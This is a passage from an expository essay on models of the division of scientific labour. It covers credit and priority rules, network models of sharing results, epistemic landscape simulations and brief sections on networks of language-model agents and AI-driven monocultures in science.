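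Rubin and Schneider next divided the scientists into an established group and a newer group, few of whose members had entered the field at first. When a scientist from each group made the same discovery, the established scientist won 42.3% of the time, lost 16.7% and otherwise tied. They also let older scientists retire and gave newcomers a preference for linking with their own group. If the newer group eventually made up half of the field, its disadvantage soon disappeared and even reversed for a while. If it made up only a tenth and the preference was strong, the disadvantage could last indefinitely.

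This affects the division of labour if scientists choose programmes partly by where people like them have recently received credit. Rubin and Schneider started a community at the best split, 70 and 30, but it soon drifted away as each group moved towards the programme where its members had been more likely to win. With the return functions above, though, misplacing 20 of the 100 scientists lowers the chance of a discovery by only half a percentage point. At least in this model, the unfairness to the people who lose credit seems a stronger reason to worry than the lost discoveries.

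### Replication and sample size

The philosopher Felipe Romero, whose work Rubin and Schneider cite, has argued that the priority rule discourages replication. If a second success earns nothing, few scientists will spend time repeating published experiments. Romero's objection also counts against the assumption that makes Priority look efficient, which is that a second discovery is worthless. That is true only if everyone can be sure the first was correct.

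Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises its probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. That second increase may matter a great deal before others build on the result. Similarly, when an alignment technique seems to work on current models, an independent check could be worth almost as much as the original finding.

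The race can also make the first result less reliable. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated a population of scientists whose research habits evolve under competition. When the model rewarded priority, the population moved towards smaller samples, which made the average study less reliable and less informative. The effect was weaker when each study was harder to set up, or when secondary results earned larger rewards (often called scoop protection).

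A standard statistical calculation shows why laboratories are tempted to run small studies, and how the resources needed to set up each study can remove the advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups, a laboratory needs about 128 participants. With 40, the chance falls to about 34%, but the laboratory can run 3.2 studies with the same number of participants. If its hypotheses are true, it will make about 1.1 discoveries with the small studies for every 0.8 with the large ones, and it will publish each of them sooner. If its hypotheses are false, the small studies will produce 3.2 times as many false alarms. But if setting up any study takes the same resources as another 100 participants, small studies yield only about 0.55 discoveries for every 0.8 from large ones, so large studies become the better choice.

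Higher set-up costs could also keep small teams from trying a new approach. Scoop protection seems safer for a field that benefits from variety, since it lets slower and more careful work survive. But it also weakens the pressure on researchers to leave an approach when someone else is likely to finish first.

### Who stays in the field

In the cases discussed so far, scientists respond to rewards by changing what they work on. A field can also change because some kinds of scientist leave more successors than others. Cailin O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models this by treating research groups as a population under selection. Successful groups grow and train students, who then start their own groups.

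Selection does not always work against risky research, because a rare but spectacular success can produce many students. But such a success is hard to repeat. A conservative group can teach its students a method that will keep producing results, while the students of a scientist who made one lucky discovery may learn nothing comparable. In that case conservative groups gradually take over. This can happen without any scientist becoming more timid, so encouraging individuals to be bold may achieve little unless their students can also get jobs.

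Established scientists decide who gets those jobs, and they may prefer people who agree with them. George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat modelled this preference in *Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences* (2018). Their model has a true paradigm and a false one, which describes the world less well. Tenured scientists favour candidates from their own paradigm. The field's power is the probability that, without this bias, they would deny tenure to someone who holds the false paradigm. When power is low, the false paradigm can take over the field, and only an increase in power can then start to move the field towards the true one.

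A simplified version shows how the trap works. Suppose senior scientists approve 60% of the candidates who share their view if that view is the better one, and 50% if it is the worse one. Scientists who hold the opposing view approve each group at a rate 30 percentage points lower. If a fifth of the senior scientists hold the better view, candidates who share it get jobs 36% of the time, and the other candidates get them 44% of the time. The better view's share shrinks further, even though every senior scientist gives some weight to quality. It grows only if more than a third of the senior scientists hold that view. If the quality gap were 30 points instead of 10, it would grow from any starting share.

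Researchers who take a minority approach can therefore be right about the evidence and still not be hired if hiring committees give that evidence too little weight. Clearer tests would help, as would letting outsiders judge some of the candidates, provided the outsiders don't share the majority's preference.

### How much runners-up lose

Strevens's account and several of these objections assume that the first team to make a discovery gets nearly all the reward. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein tested this assumption in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which let Hill and Stein find teams that had been racing to solve the same structure, including teams that never published.

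They analysed more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish. A losing project was almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and its paper received 21% fewer citations over the first five years. Stein (2021) reports nearly the same figures in her doctoral thesis and finds only modest effects on careers. Runners-up therefore lose some credit but keep most of it.

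This weakens the claim that the priority rule distributes scientists well when a second success is worthless, because a penalty of a fifth is too small to produce most of the effect that Strevens attributed to the rule. In the community of 100, suppose the runner-up keeps 79% of the winner's credit. If the two programmes are equally likely to finish first, scientists settle at 40 and 60, almost exactly the split under Marge. Even if the stronger programme always finishes first, only 43 people join it, compared with 82 when the winner takes everything and 70 at the optimum.

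His broader principle is easier to defend. If society should reward scientists for what they contribute, and a second result helps to confirm the first, then the second team deserves some credit. The right share depends on how doubtful the first result was. Four fifths looks generous for solved structures, which may need less confirmation than most findings, but it could be about right in a field where first results often turn out to be wrong.

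Hill and Stein compared teams solving the same structure, often with similar methods, while the scientists in Strevens's model choose between different programmes. Teams that gave up before depositing any data don't appear in the archive, and they may have lost far more than the teams that do. Scientists act on what they expect to lose, and Kellogg Insight describes their fear of being scooped as exaggerated. That fear could still keep people out of a race they expect to lose, as Strevens's argument requires, but it would also make those who stay rush. Publicising the real penalty for being scooped might therefore make results more reliable while leaving more people on the same problem.

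## Network models of sharing results and abandoning options too soon

Rewards can keep a research community divided by drawing some scientists to an approach that they think is second best. The philosopher Kevin Zollman described another way in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Scientists who have seen different evidence can disagree about which approach is best, and each can work on the one they favour. If they share every result, a run of bad luck can persuade all of them to abandon the better approach. They then stop testing it, so they don't find out that it was better.

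In Zollman's example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. Their confidence that the new treatment is better starts at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it try it. The other two keep using the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one.

Suppose that the new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each result multiplies the odds on the new treatment by two thirds. If all four researchers hear both results, their confidence falls to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again. This happens 16% of the time. If the most confident researcher had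 seen only her own result, she would still have been at 0.56 and would have run another trial.

### The bandit model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the general version of this problem in 1998. It is a bandit model, in which agents learn how good an option is only by trying it or by seeing others try it. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) Zollman simulated it on a computer, with settings that Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor give in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017):

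1. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and nobody knows which. In fact B is better, and ε is 0.001.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better.
3. In each round, scientists whose belief is above one half try B 1,000 times. The others use A.
4. All scientists then apply Bayes's rule to their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
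5. The run ends when everyone uses A, because no more evidence about B can arrive, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

If a scientist sees s successes in n trials of B, the odds that B is better change by a factor of

((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. With ε at 0.001, a batch of 1,000 trials contains 501 successes on average, but the number typically varies by about 16 in either direction. About 46% of batches therefore contain more failures than successes and count as evidence against the better option.

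Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is the same ring, except that one scientist exchanges results with everybody. In the complete network, every scientist sees everybody's results.

Bala and Goyal had already proved that infinitely many scientists arranged in a line, each sharing results only with the neighbours on either side, are certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. The guarantee disappears if there is also a "royal family", a small group whose results everyone sees, because unlucky results from that group can mislead everyone at once.

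Zollman found a similar pattern in small communities. Over 10,000 runs for each network and community size, the cycle was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten scientists, the community settles on the better option about 97% of the time in a cycle and 89% in a complete network. This advantage of sharing less is now known as the Zollman effect. Unequal influence can't be its main cause, since the complete network did worst even though everyone in it has equal influence.

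### Why pooled results can mislead everyone

A smaller case, with invented numbers, shows how the effect arises in a single round. The known option succeeds half the time and the new one 55% of the time. Two scientists start with the same belief about the new option, a Beta(3,2) distribution, as if they had already seen it succeed three times and fail twice. They estimate its success rate at 3/5, so both try it ten times.

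After s successes in ten trials, a scientist's estimate becomes (3 + s)/15. It falls below one half if s is four or less, which has probability 0.26. If the two scientists keep their results to themselves, the chance that both abandon the new option is 0.26 × 0.26, or 0.07. If they pool their results, their estimate after s successes in twenty trials is (3 + s)/25, and both abandon the option if s is nine or less, which has probability 0.25.

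Pooling slightly lowers the risk to each scientist, from 26% to 25%, but raises the risk to the community because the scientists now make the mistake together. When they work separately, there is a 39% chance that exactly one of them continues, and that person's later results could persuade the other to resume, provided the other hears about them. The benefit therefore comes from sharing slowly or with few people, not from keeping results secret forever.

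### Speed against reliability

To test whether the pattern held beyond the original three networks, Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six scientists. Among networks of six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks did worse. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the community in two.

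Scientists in sparse networks changed their minds more slowly. Among networks of six scientists, about four times as many scientists switched options after disappointing results in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one scientist was still trying the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody trying it in the next round.

Favorable results also spread slowly in a sparse network. The five fastest networks were complete or nearly complete, and Zollman found that a small gain in reliability sometimes took a lot of extra time. He did not think there was a correct balance between speed and reliability. A community should limit the flow of results if it must get the right answer however long that takes, and share more if it needs an answer soon.

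Zollman counted only cases in which the new option was better. When the old option is better, every network eventually settles on it, and sharing less only delays this. Limiting communication therefore slows a field down whether or not there is a neglected approach worth finding.

Muldoon and Weisberg's scientists divided themselves badly when they could not see what enough of their colleagues were working on. Zollman's findings are compatible with this because he hid experimental results rather than information about who was working on what. A field could publish a full list of its projects and still let separate groups finish their tests before comparing results.

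### Stubborn scientists

The long neglect of the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers prompted Zollman to publish a second version of the model in 2010. Frey and Šešelja summarise it in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. The scientists are now unsure about both options, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.499. Their starting beliefs are beta distributions like the one in the two-scientist case, with both numbers drawn at random from between 0 and 4. Each belief counts for at most eight trials, so the first batch of 1,000 overwhelms it. Sparse networks again did best.

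Zollman then made the scientists more stubborn by letting the numbers go as high as 7,000, so that a starting belief could weigh as much as 14,000 trials. This reversed the order of the networks. In the complete network, stubborn scientists kept testing both options until they had enough evidence to change their minds. In the cycle, they saw so little evidence that many communities still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failures. Limited communication or stubbornness alone could prevent a hasty consensus, but together they often prevented consensus in the time available. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement.

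Frey and Šešelja point out that the reversal depends on when Zollman stopped the simulation. If it runs long enough, stubborn scientists in every network end up with the better theory. Few links combined with strong opinions therefore delay agreement but don't prevent it, though this difference may not matter in a field with a deadline.

In the two-scientist case, stubbornness makes pooling much safer. Suppose the scientists start with Beta(30,20), which gives the same estimate of 0.6 but ten times the weight. If they pool their results, the chance that they abandon the better option after the first round falls from 25% to under 0.2%. But stubbornness also makes them more reluctant to give up a bad option. If the new option succeeded only 45% of the time, they would drop it after the first round in 2% of cases, compared with 59% for the less stubborn pair.

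### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the effect is often too small to detect. With ten scientists and batches of 1,000 trials, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, rather than Zollman's 50.1%, and zero from 52.5% upwards. The advantage shrinks because fewer batches count against the better option under the updating formula. The share that does falls from 46% at a success rate of 50.1% to 25% at 51% and 5% at 52.5%.

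The effect also shrank in large communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle found it in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977, so a community using the cycle would wait about a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point. Larger batches of trials reduced the effect as well.

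The same three changes can be made to the two-scientist case, one at a time. The table gives the chance that everyone abandons the better option after the first round.

| | Nobody shares | Everybody pools results |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| New option succeeds 65% of the time | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 trials each instead of ten | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Ten scientists instead of two | almost 0 | 0.13 |

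Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, because there are few researchers, small batches of data or small differences between the options. In their model, sparse networks were never less accurate, only slower. In a 2016 preprint they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In the milder published version, they say their results should lower confidence to some degree that sharing less helps. They admit that nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model.

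They also object to the remedy, since it withholds data from scientists when good data are scarce. A field could instead require more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory, or rely on researchers who keep testing an option after it starts to look worse. Either would let everyone use all the available results.

### Exploration and free-riding

Scientists in Zollman's models never try an option they think is worse. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) let them do so. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model, each of eight scientists usually chooses the option with the best average result so far, but with probability ε tries the other one. This ε is unrelated to the earlier one. The worse option always pays 0. The better one pays 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so it often looks worse.

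Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle earned more per round than the complete network when the scientists rarely explored (for example, at a rate of 5%) and less when they explored often (for example, at 35%). They again found that the choice of network mattered less when the better option was easier to recognise.

A little exploration is therefore not enough to make full sharing the best policy in this model. At a rate of 5%, at least one of the eight scientists explores in about a third of all rounds, so nobody abandons an option for good. But a bad early record may still take many rounds to outweigh, and everyone in a complete network sees it. At 35%, the community gets steady evidence about both options and gains by spreading it quickly, but each scientist spends more than a third of the time deliberately using the option that looks worse.

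Few scientists would volunteer for that, because they can learn from others' exploration without exploring themselves. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a small game with this structure. Each round, players can take a safe reward of 10 or give up 8 to try an unknown option whose value is the same for everyone. That value is 24, for a net reward of 16, and one player's attempt reveals it to anyone watching.

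Suppose ten players have ten rounds left and think the unknown option has a 20% chance of being worth 24 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. A player who tries it gains 6 a round if it is good and loses 18 once if it is bad. The expected result is a loss of 2.4, so no selfish player tries it. But if the other nine can watch and copy a success from the next round on, they expect to gain about 97 between them, which far outweighs the expected loss to the player who tries it.

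Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, proved that free-riding leads to too little experimentation in a broad class of such games, where players base their choices on what everyone currently believes. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, found that people's behaviour in a laboratory version was consistent with free-riding, although some were "lonely pioneers", experimenting while others held back. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that scientists left to themselves will not always explore enough, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve results.

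### Waiting before switching

Ordinary caution may give scientists some of the same protection. The scientists in Zollman's model change options as soon as the other looks even slightly better, whereas real scientists have equipment, skills and half-finished projects that make switching difficult. They may also reasonably think that a theory that is doing badly deserves more time.

Frey and Šešelja added this inertia to Zollman's second model. Their scientists switched only after the rival theory had looked better for ten rounds. In other runs, they treated the theories as equally good unless the estimated success rates differed by more than 0.1. Both theories' actual success rates started close to one half, but during a run the better theory's rate slowly rose as scientists worked on it, while the worse theory's rate fell. A community that made the wrong choice would therefore eventually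 discover its mistake, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long it took to settle on the better theory.

They ran each version 10,000 times with communities of 4 to 11 scientists. The cycle beat the complete network when the scientists had neither inertia nor a margin for treating theories as equal, but adding either one removed or reversed this advantage. The communities were small and the theories were almost equally good at first, which are the conditions where Rosenstock and colleagues found the strongest Zollman effect. So even a hard problem may not justify sharing less if scientists are slow to switch theories.

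Results from a quite different model also favour sharing. In Borg, Frey and colleagues' *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2018), a theory is a branching set of arguments, and scientists explore it one argument at a time. They find objections from rival theories and look for replies. Every few rounds they compare how many defensible arguments each theory has, and switch if their own has fallen too far behind. Reading a colleague's results takes time away from research.

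Borg and colleagues simulated communities of 10 to 100 scientists. Groups that never shared their results did worst, and more sharing either helped or did no harm. A scientist in this model who gets bad news about a theory looks for an answer before giving the theory up, which gives it some of the protection that inertia provides. The comparison with Zollman is not exact, because Borg and colleagues counted a run as successful if no theory had more scientists than the best one, even if the community was still divided, and they ran each setting only 100 times.

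### Networks of language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun testing communication networks with groups of language-model agents. These agents read and argue instead of applying Bayes's rule to a number, and an experimenter can rerun the same group with different links. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) compared five networks, including a ring and a complete network, using the same agents, first answers, tasks and amount of interaction. Accuracy rose in all five, but at different rates and by different amounts. A group could also come to agree while becoming less accurate, so agreement was not evidence that discussion had helped.

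*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives clearer support to Zollman's worry. Groups of agents wrote scientific proposals, and dense communication contributed to premature consensus. Adding agents did not guarantee more varied ideas. The groups produced a wider range of ideas when agents wrote theirs down before seeing anyone else's, or when they worked in separate subgroups, and the judged quality differed only modestly. But a proposal has no known correct answer, so the experiment can't establish that the more varied groups would eventually have found a better option.

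Language-model agents may be especially prone to abandon options early. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models did not explore reliably in bandit problems unless their prompts encouraged it, for example by asking them to reason step by step. It also warns that such findings change from one generation of models to the next. Zollman's communities also begin with randomly varied opinions, while several copies of one model probably begin with similar ones.

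The advantage of teamwork may also depend on how capable the agents are. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), which studies language models searching for scientific laws, describes a comparison in which the gains from coordination shrank as single agents became more capable. This fits the finding that networks matter less on easier problems, though the comparison was between teams and individuals, not sparse and dense networks.

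In all these models and most of these tests, the experimenter decides who hears from whom. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) let agents choose. Among agents built on one model whose tasks fully overlapped, 46% read their peers' messages when they could make four queries of their own, 80% when they could make sixteen, and 46% when they could make thirty-two. A field that tried to design its communication network would have to allow for researchers who ignore some of what they are sent and seek out other information themselves.

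### Which kinds of diversity to encourage

The philosophers Jingyi Wu and Cailin O'Connor compared limited communication, stubbornness and exploration with several other sources of transient diversity. Some of these are faults that help the group in the models. Scientists with a mild confirmation bias, who attend more to evidence that fits their beliefs, do better as a group than unbiased ones because they keep testing more options. With a strong bias, the community splits into camps that never agree. A dominant group that ignores a marginalised group's results learns more slowly and so tests more options. The marginalised group sees everyone's results and reaches the truth more often. Companies that read academic research but keep their own results secret get the same advantage.

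Wu and O'Connor did not recommend any of these. Ignoring people because of who they are is unjust, and the group that learns more may still get little credit for it. Encouraging bias or stubbornness risks lasting division, and the right amount would be hard to set. They also rejected a general reduction in communication, because a field that misjudged how hard its problem was would slow down without any benefit. They approved of temporary isolation as a check on errors. For example, four teams working on the Event Horizon Telescope's picture of a black hole used different methods and did not compare images until each had finished its own.

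Wu and O'Connor prefer to have funding bodies pay for exploration. Most of the money would go to the most promising approaches and the rest to others, with more for exploration when accuracy matters more than speed. This comes closest to what decision theorists advise for a single person with a bandit problem, who should usually choose the best option but sometimes test another. It also deals with free-riding, since scientists would no longer have to explore at their own expense. They also suggest long grants for laboratories that can't easily change direction, and extra compensation for researchers who take on projects that will probably fail.

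They also recommended promoting the work of marginalised researchers, making research communities more demographically diverse, and requiring companies to share their findings, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to do the research. Sharing findings would spread what companies have learned, but by the logic of Zollman's model, the increased communication could also remove some of the diversity that secrecy had preserved.

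A funder can do all this only if it knows which approaches look promising, and scientists often disagree about that. In such cases, Wu and O'Connor suggested a lottery among proposals that pass a basic quality test, perhaps with better odds for the approaches that reviewers prefer. Funders also have limited influence over research that companies pay for, and businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States.

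Wu and O'Connor noted that bandit models may understate how much exploration a field needs. In these models, a scientist tests a weak option only because it might turn out to be better than it looks. In real research, an approach that is worse than its rival can still lead to a third approach that beats both. For instance, a drug that does little by itself may work very well when combined with another treatment that nobody has tried. A community that correctly identified the better of its two current options and dropped the other would miss this third approach.

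## Landscape models of mavericks, followers and research strategy

In epistemic landscape models, scientists move around a map on which each point is an approach, neighbouring points are similar approaches, and height represents scientific value. They learn how valuable an approach is by trying it. Unlike in bandit models, they can reach a new approach by way of a weaker one.

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) introduced these models to study topics about as broad as that of a specialised conference, where many different results are worth having. For example, after one group of chemists made artificial DNA bases, a second built them into a strand of DNA and a third calculated how stable the new molecules were. Each success gave other groups something to work on, whereas in Kitcher's molecule case the first success would have ended the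 search.

### Mavericks and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon's map is a grid of 101 by 101 approaches whose opposite edges join up. Two smooth hills rise from a plain of worthless approaches. Scientists start at random places on the plain and follow one of three rules in each round:

- Controls ignore everyone else. They step forward, and continue if the new approach is better than the last. If it is worse, they step back and turn in a random direction. If it is equally good, they have a 2% chance of taking a step in a random direction.
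- Followers look at the eight neighbouring approaches. If someone has already tried one that is better than their own, they move to it. If people have tried some of the neighbours but none is better, they move to an untried one, or stop if there is none. If nobody has tried any, they pick one at random.
- Mavericks move to a random untried neighbour as long as their current approach is at least as good as their previous one. If there is no untried neighbour, they move to a better one or stop. If their current approach is worse than the previous one, they step back and turn in a random direction.

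Mavericks did far better than controls and followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took 6,075 rounds on average, and ten followers never found both. Even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured what share of the significant approaches (those on the hills) a community had tried. With 400 scientists, mavericks tried 90% of them in 200 rounds, while followers tried 17% in 1,000 rounds.

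Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised this share from 7% to 15%. Adding ten to 400 followers raised it by more, from 17% to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks also help followers to get unstuck. On these figures, a community should consist entirely of mavericks. Weisberg and Muldoon nevertheless recommended a few mavericks among many followers. They assumed that mavericks need more resources because they can borrow less equipment and background work from colleagues, but the model does not include this difference.

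### An error in the code

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, became suspicious when they tried some very simple rules. Ten scientists who walked in straight lines, ignoring the value of anything they tried, found both peaks in 1,855 steps on average, less than a third of the time the controls took.

The original program differed from the published rules. Followers should have moved to a tried approach only if it was better than their own, but the code used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". A lone follower on the plain would therefore take one step, then move back and forth forever between its new approach and the equally good one it had just left. A similar error kept the controls stationary 98% of the time on the plain, so they made only about 120 moves in 6,075 rounds.

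Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and added their own strategy, the swarm, adapted from models of fish and birds. Swarm scientists match the direction of nearby colleagues but swerve away from anyone who gets too close. On a hill, they also have a small chance at each step of guessing the way to the top. In a second version, they keep their distance from one another but don't match directions.

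| | Runs in which 10 scientists found both peaks | Significant approaches that 100 scientists tried in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 100% | 67% |
| Followers | 79% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 75% | 37% |
| Swarm, matching directions | 100% | 81% |
| Swarm, keeping apart | 100% | 86% |

Alexander and colleagues acknowledged that the swarm's lead in the last column means little, because the other scientists stop when they reach a peak and the swarm does not. But the controls and the mavericks both stop at peaks, and the controls did better on both measures despite ignoring everything their colleagues did. The mavericks also did worse than in the original paper, where ten of them nearly always found both peaks and a hundred tried 55% of the significant approaches.

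In the corrected model, mavericks still cover more of the hills than followers, and adding them to a community of followers increases the total coverage, but only through the approaches the mavericks try themselves. A hundred followers tried 23% of the significant approaches without mavericks and 21% with 50 mavericks among them. The model therefore does not support the idea that mavericks make other scientists more productive.

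*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language. This is compatible with the finding above if the new program copied the rules as the old one had implemented them. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also found that small changes to the scientists' rules could make an important difference to the results. This is a problem for any advice about real mavericks, because no one can specify their behaviour as exactly as a rule for moving on a grid.

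### Explorers and extractors

Followers also seem unrealistic because they often repeat what a colleague has just done, for no gain. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) attributed the result that everyone should be a maverick to such implausible choices. An earlier draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma, 2013), describes an alternative in which all scientists prefer untried approaches. Explorers choose the approaches least like what others nearby have done, and climb hills when nobody else is around. Extractors choose untried approaches as close as possible to the best one that others nearby have found.

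Thoma simulated 40 scientists on a similar map with two hills and varied how far they could see and move. The table gives the share of the map's total value they had discovered after 150 rounds. The mixed group was 50% explorers in the first column and 40% in the second.

| | One step at a time | Up to ten steps at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All extractors | 30% | 85% |
| Mixed group | 60% | 93% |
| All explorers | 67% | 58% |

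When scientists could move ten steps, explorers found the hills and extractors then worked through them, while explorers on their own tended to leave good areas too soon. When scientists could move only one step, mixing the two types helped little, because extractors avoid approaches that someone has already tried and so could not cross an explorer's trail to reach a hill on the other side. Thoma suspected that this obstacle exists only because the map has two dimensions. She also found longer moves more realistic. If a round represents a month, scientists who can move only one step cannot take up an approach that is two months' work away from their own.

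Groups did worse again when their members could see the whole map. Every extractor rushed to the best discovery so far, and when someone found a higher hill, they all left the first one half explored. After 300 rounds, the best mixture had discovered 79% of the total value, while groups with a range of ten had found almost everything. Thoma's extractors know exactly how good their approach is and leave it because they have heard of a better one, whereas Zollman's scientists abandon a good approach because they share misleading results.

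In the mixed groups with a range of ten, explorers discovered less value per move than extractors. Scientists who cared only about the value of their own discoveries would therefore all want to be extractors. Thoma suggested that the extra prestige and grants for novel work may keep some scientists exploring, much as Strevens thought the priority rule keeps some on less popular programmes.

Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, objected to how Weisberg and Muldoon measured success. A community whose members all quickly reach the highest peak scores well on finding peaks, even though they are all doing the same work. Their other measure, the share of significant approaches tried, is no better on a map with many low hills, because it counts a nearly worthless approach as much as an excellent one. In Pöyhönen's own model, exploring an approach uses up its value, so a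 community cannot keep benefiting from one peak indefinitely. Mixing scientists who learn from others with scientists who work alone helped only when the research problem was difficult enough.

### Copying a better approach instead of the best one

A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to search, because anyone who reaches a slope can climb to the top. But the parts of a real research approach depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory's experiment and its method of analysis together score 0.6. Changing either one alone lowers the score to 0.4, but changing both raises it to 0.9. A scientist who changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6.

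The NK model, which biologists developed to study how genes work together, produces maps full of such traps. In this model, an approach is a list of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes an amount that depends on that choice and on K others, and the approach's score is the average of the N contributions. If K is zero, the map has a single peak. As K rises, the map becomes more rugged and similar approaches have less similar scores.

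Alexander and colleagues used the NK model to test whether scientists should copy one another's successful changes. When each choice's contribution was random, copying made almost no difference to the final score, because a change that works with one scientist's other choices may not work with another's. When similar approaches had similar scores, copying made the search much faster, cutting the average from 995 steps to 253 with 96 choices and K at 8. They concluded that the value of social learning depends on the landscape's shape, which scientists cannot know in advance. Pöyhönen replied that they were treating a research topic as a search for one best solution, when a topic contains many complementary approaches. The NK model therefore seems better suited to problems that have a best solution.

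In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) asked which colleague a scientist should copy on a rugged landscape. Wu simulated pairs of communities with the same network of 100 scientists and the same starting approaches. Each approach consisted of 20 binary choices, which gives over a million possible approaches. In most rounds, scientists changed one choice at random and kept the change if it improved their score. Every few rounds, they copied a neighbour's whole approach. Scientists in one community copied their highest-scoring neighbour, while those in the other copied a random neighbour who scored higher than they did.

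The community that copied the best approach was ahead at first and agreed sooner, but the community that chose at random ended with the higher score. Suppose that two approaches have scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and that small improvements can raise the first to 0.9 but the second only to 0.7. If everyone copies the best, they all move to the second approach and stop at 0.7. If they choose at random, some of them work on the first and discover that it can reach 0.9, and the others can then copy them. This transient diversity arises here without stubborn scientists or limits on communication. As the network became denser, the final score fell sharply in the community that copied the best but stayed high in the one that chose at random.

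The scientists need enough time to improve what they have before they copy again. When they copied every two to five rounds, choosing at random won under every setting Wu tried. It sometimes lost when they copied every round, because the others could copy a group on a modest peak before reaching a higher one.

Free-riding remains a problem. In a mixed community, scientists who copied the best did better early on than those who chose at random, and everyone eventually settled on the same approach. The mixed community ended up doing better than one where everybody copied the best, but worse than one where everybody chose at random. Choosing at random is still a smaller sacrifice than deliberately trying an inferior option, because scientists who choose at random never accept a lower score than they already have.

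### Advice from AI systems

If many researchers ask the same AI system for advice, they may all copy the same leader without realising it. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses the NK model to study this risk. The paper uses "epistemic monoculture" as earlier critics of AI in science did, to mean a community whose members all do research in much the same way.

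The simulation had 100 researchers, each with a strategy made up of 20 choices. An AI system could advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to run a trial with patients. On their own, researchers could test changes only within their speciality, which usually covered ten of the 20 choices. In each round, each researcher copied their best neighbour with a probability of 0.1. Otherwise they either asked the AI or tried a change themselves, and kept a change only if it improved their score.

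The simplest AI advised everyone to copy all ten AI-related choices of the most successful researcher. This reduced the variety of strategies by about a quarter on average. Its effect on the community's final score depended on how closely the two halves of the problem were connected. In the main runs, ten choices determined each contribution. If at least eight of them were in the same half, low or moderate use of the AI raised the score. If only six or seven were, the AI made little difference at best and did harm when researchers used it heavily.

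The AI's advice brought early gains even in communities that it later harmed. Researchers who could test 15 of the 20 choices themselves often ended up worse off with the AI than without it, because they lost more by giving up their own exploration. Researchers who could test only five kept a small benefit when the halves were separate enough. Early productivity gains from AI are therefore weak evidence that a field will benefit in the long run.

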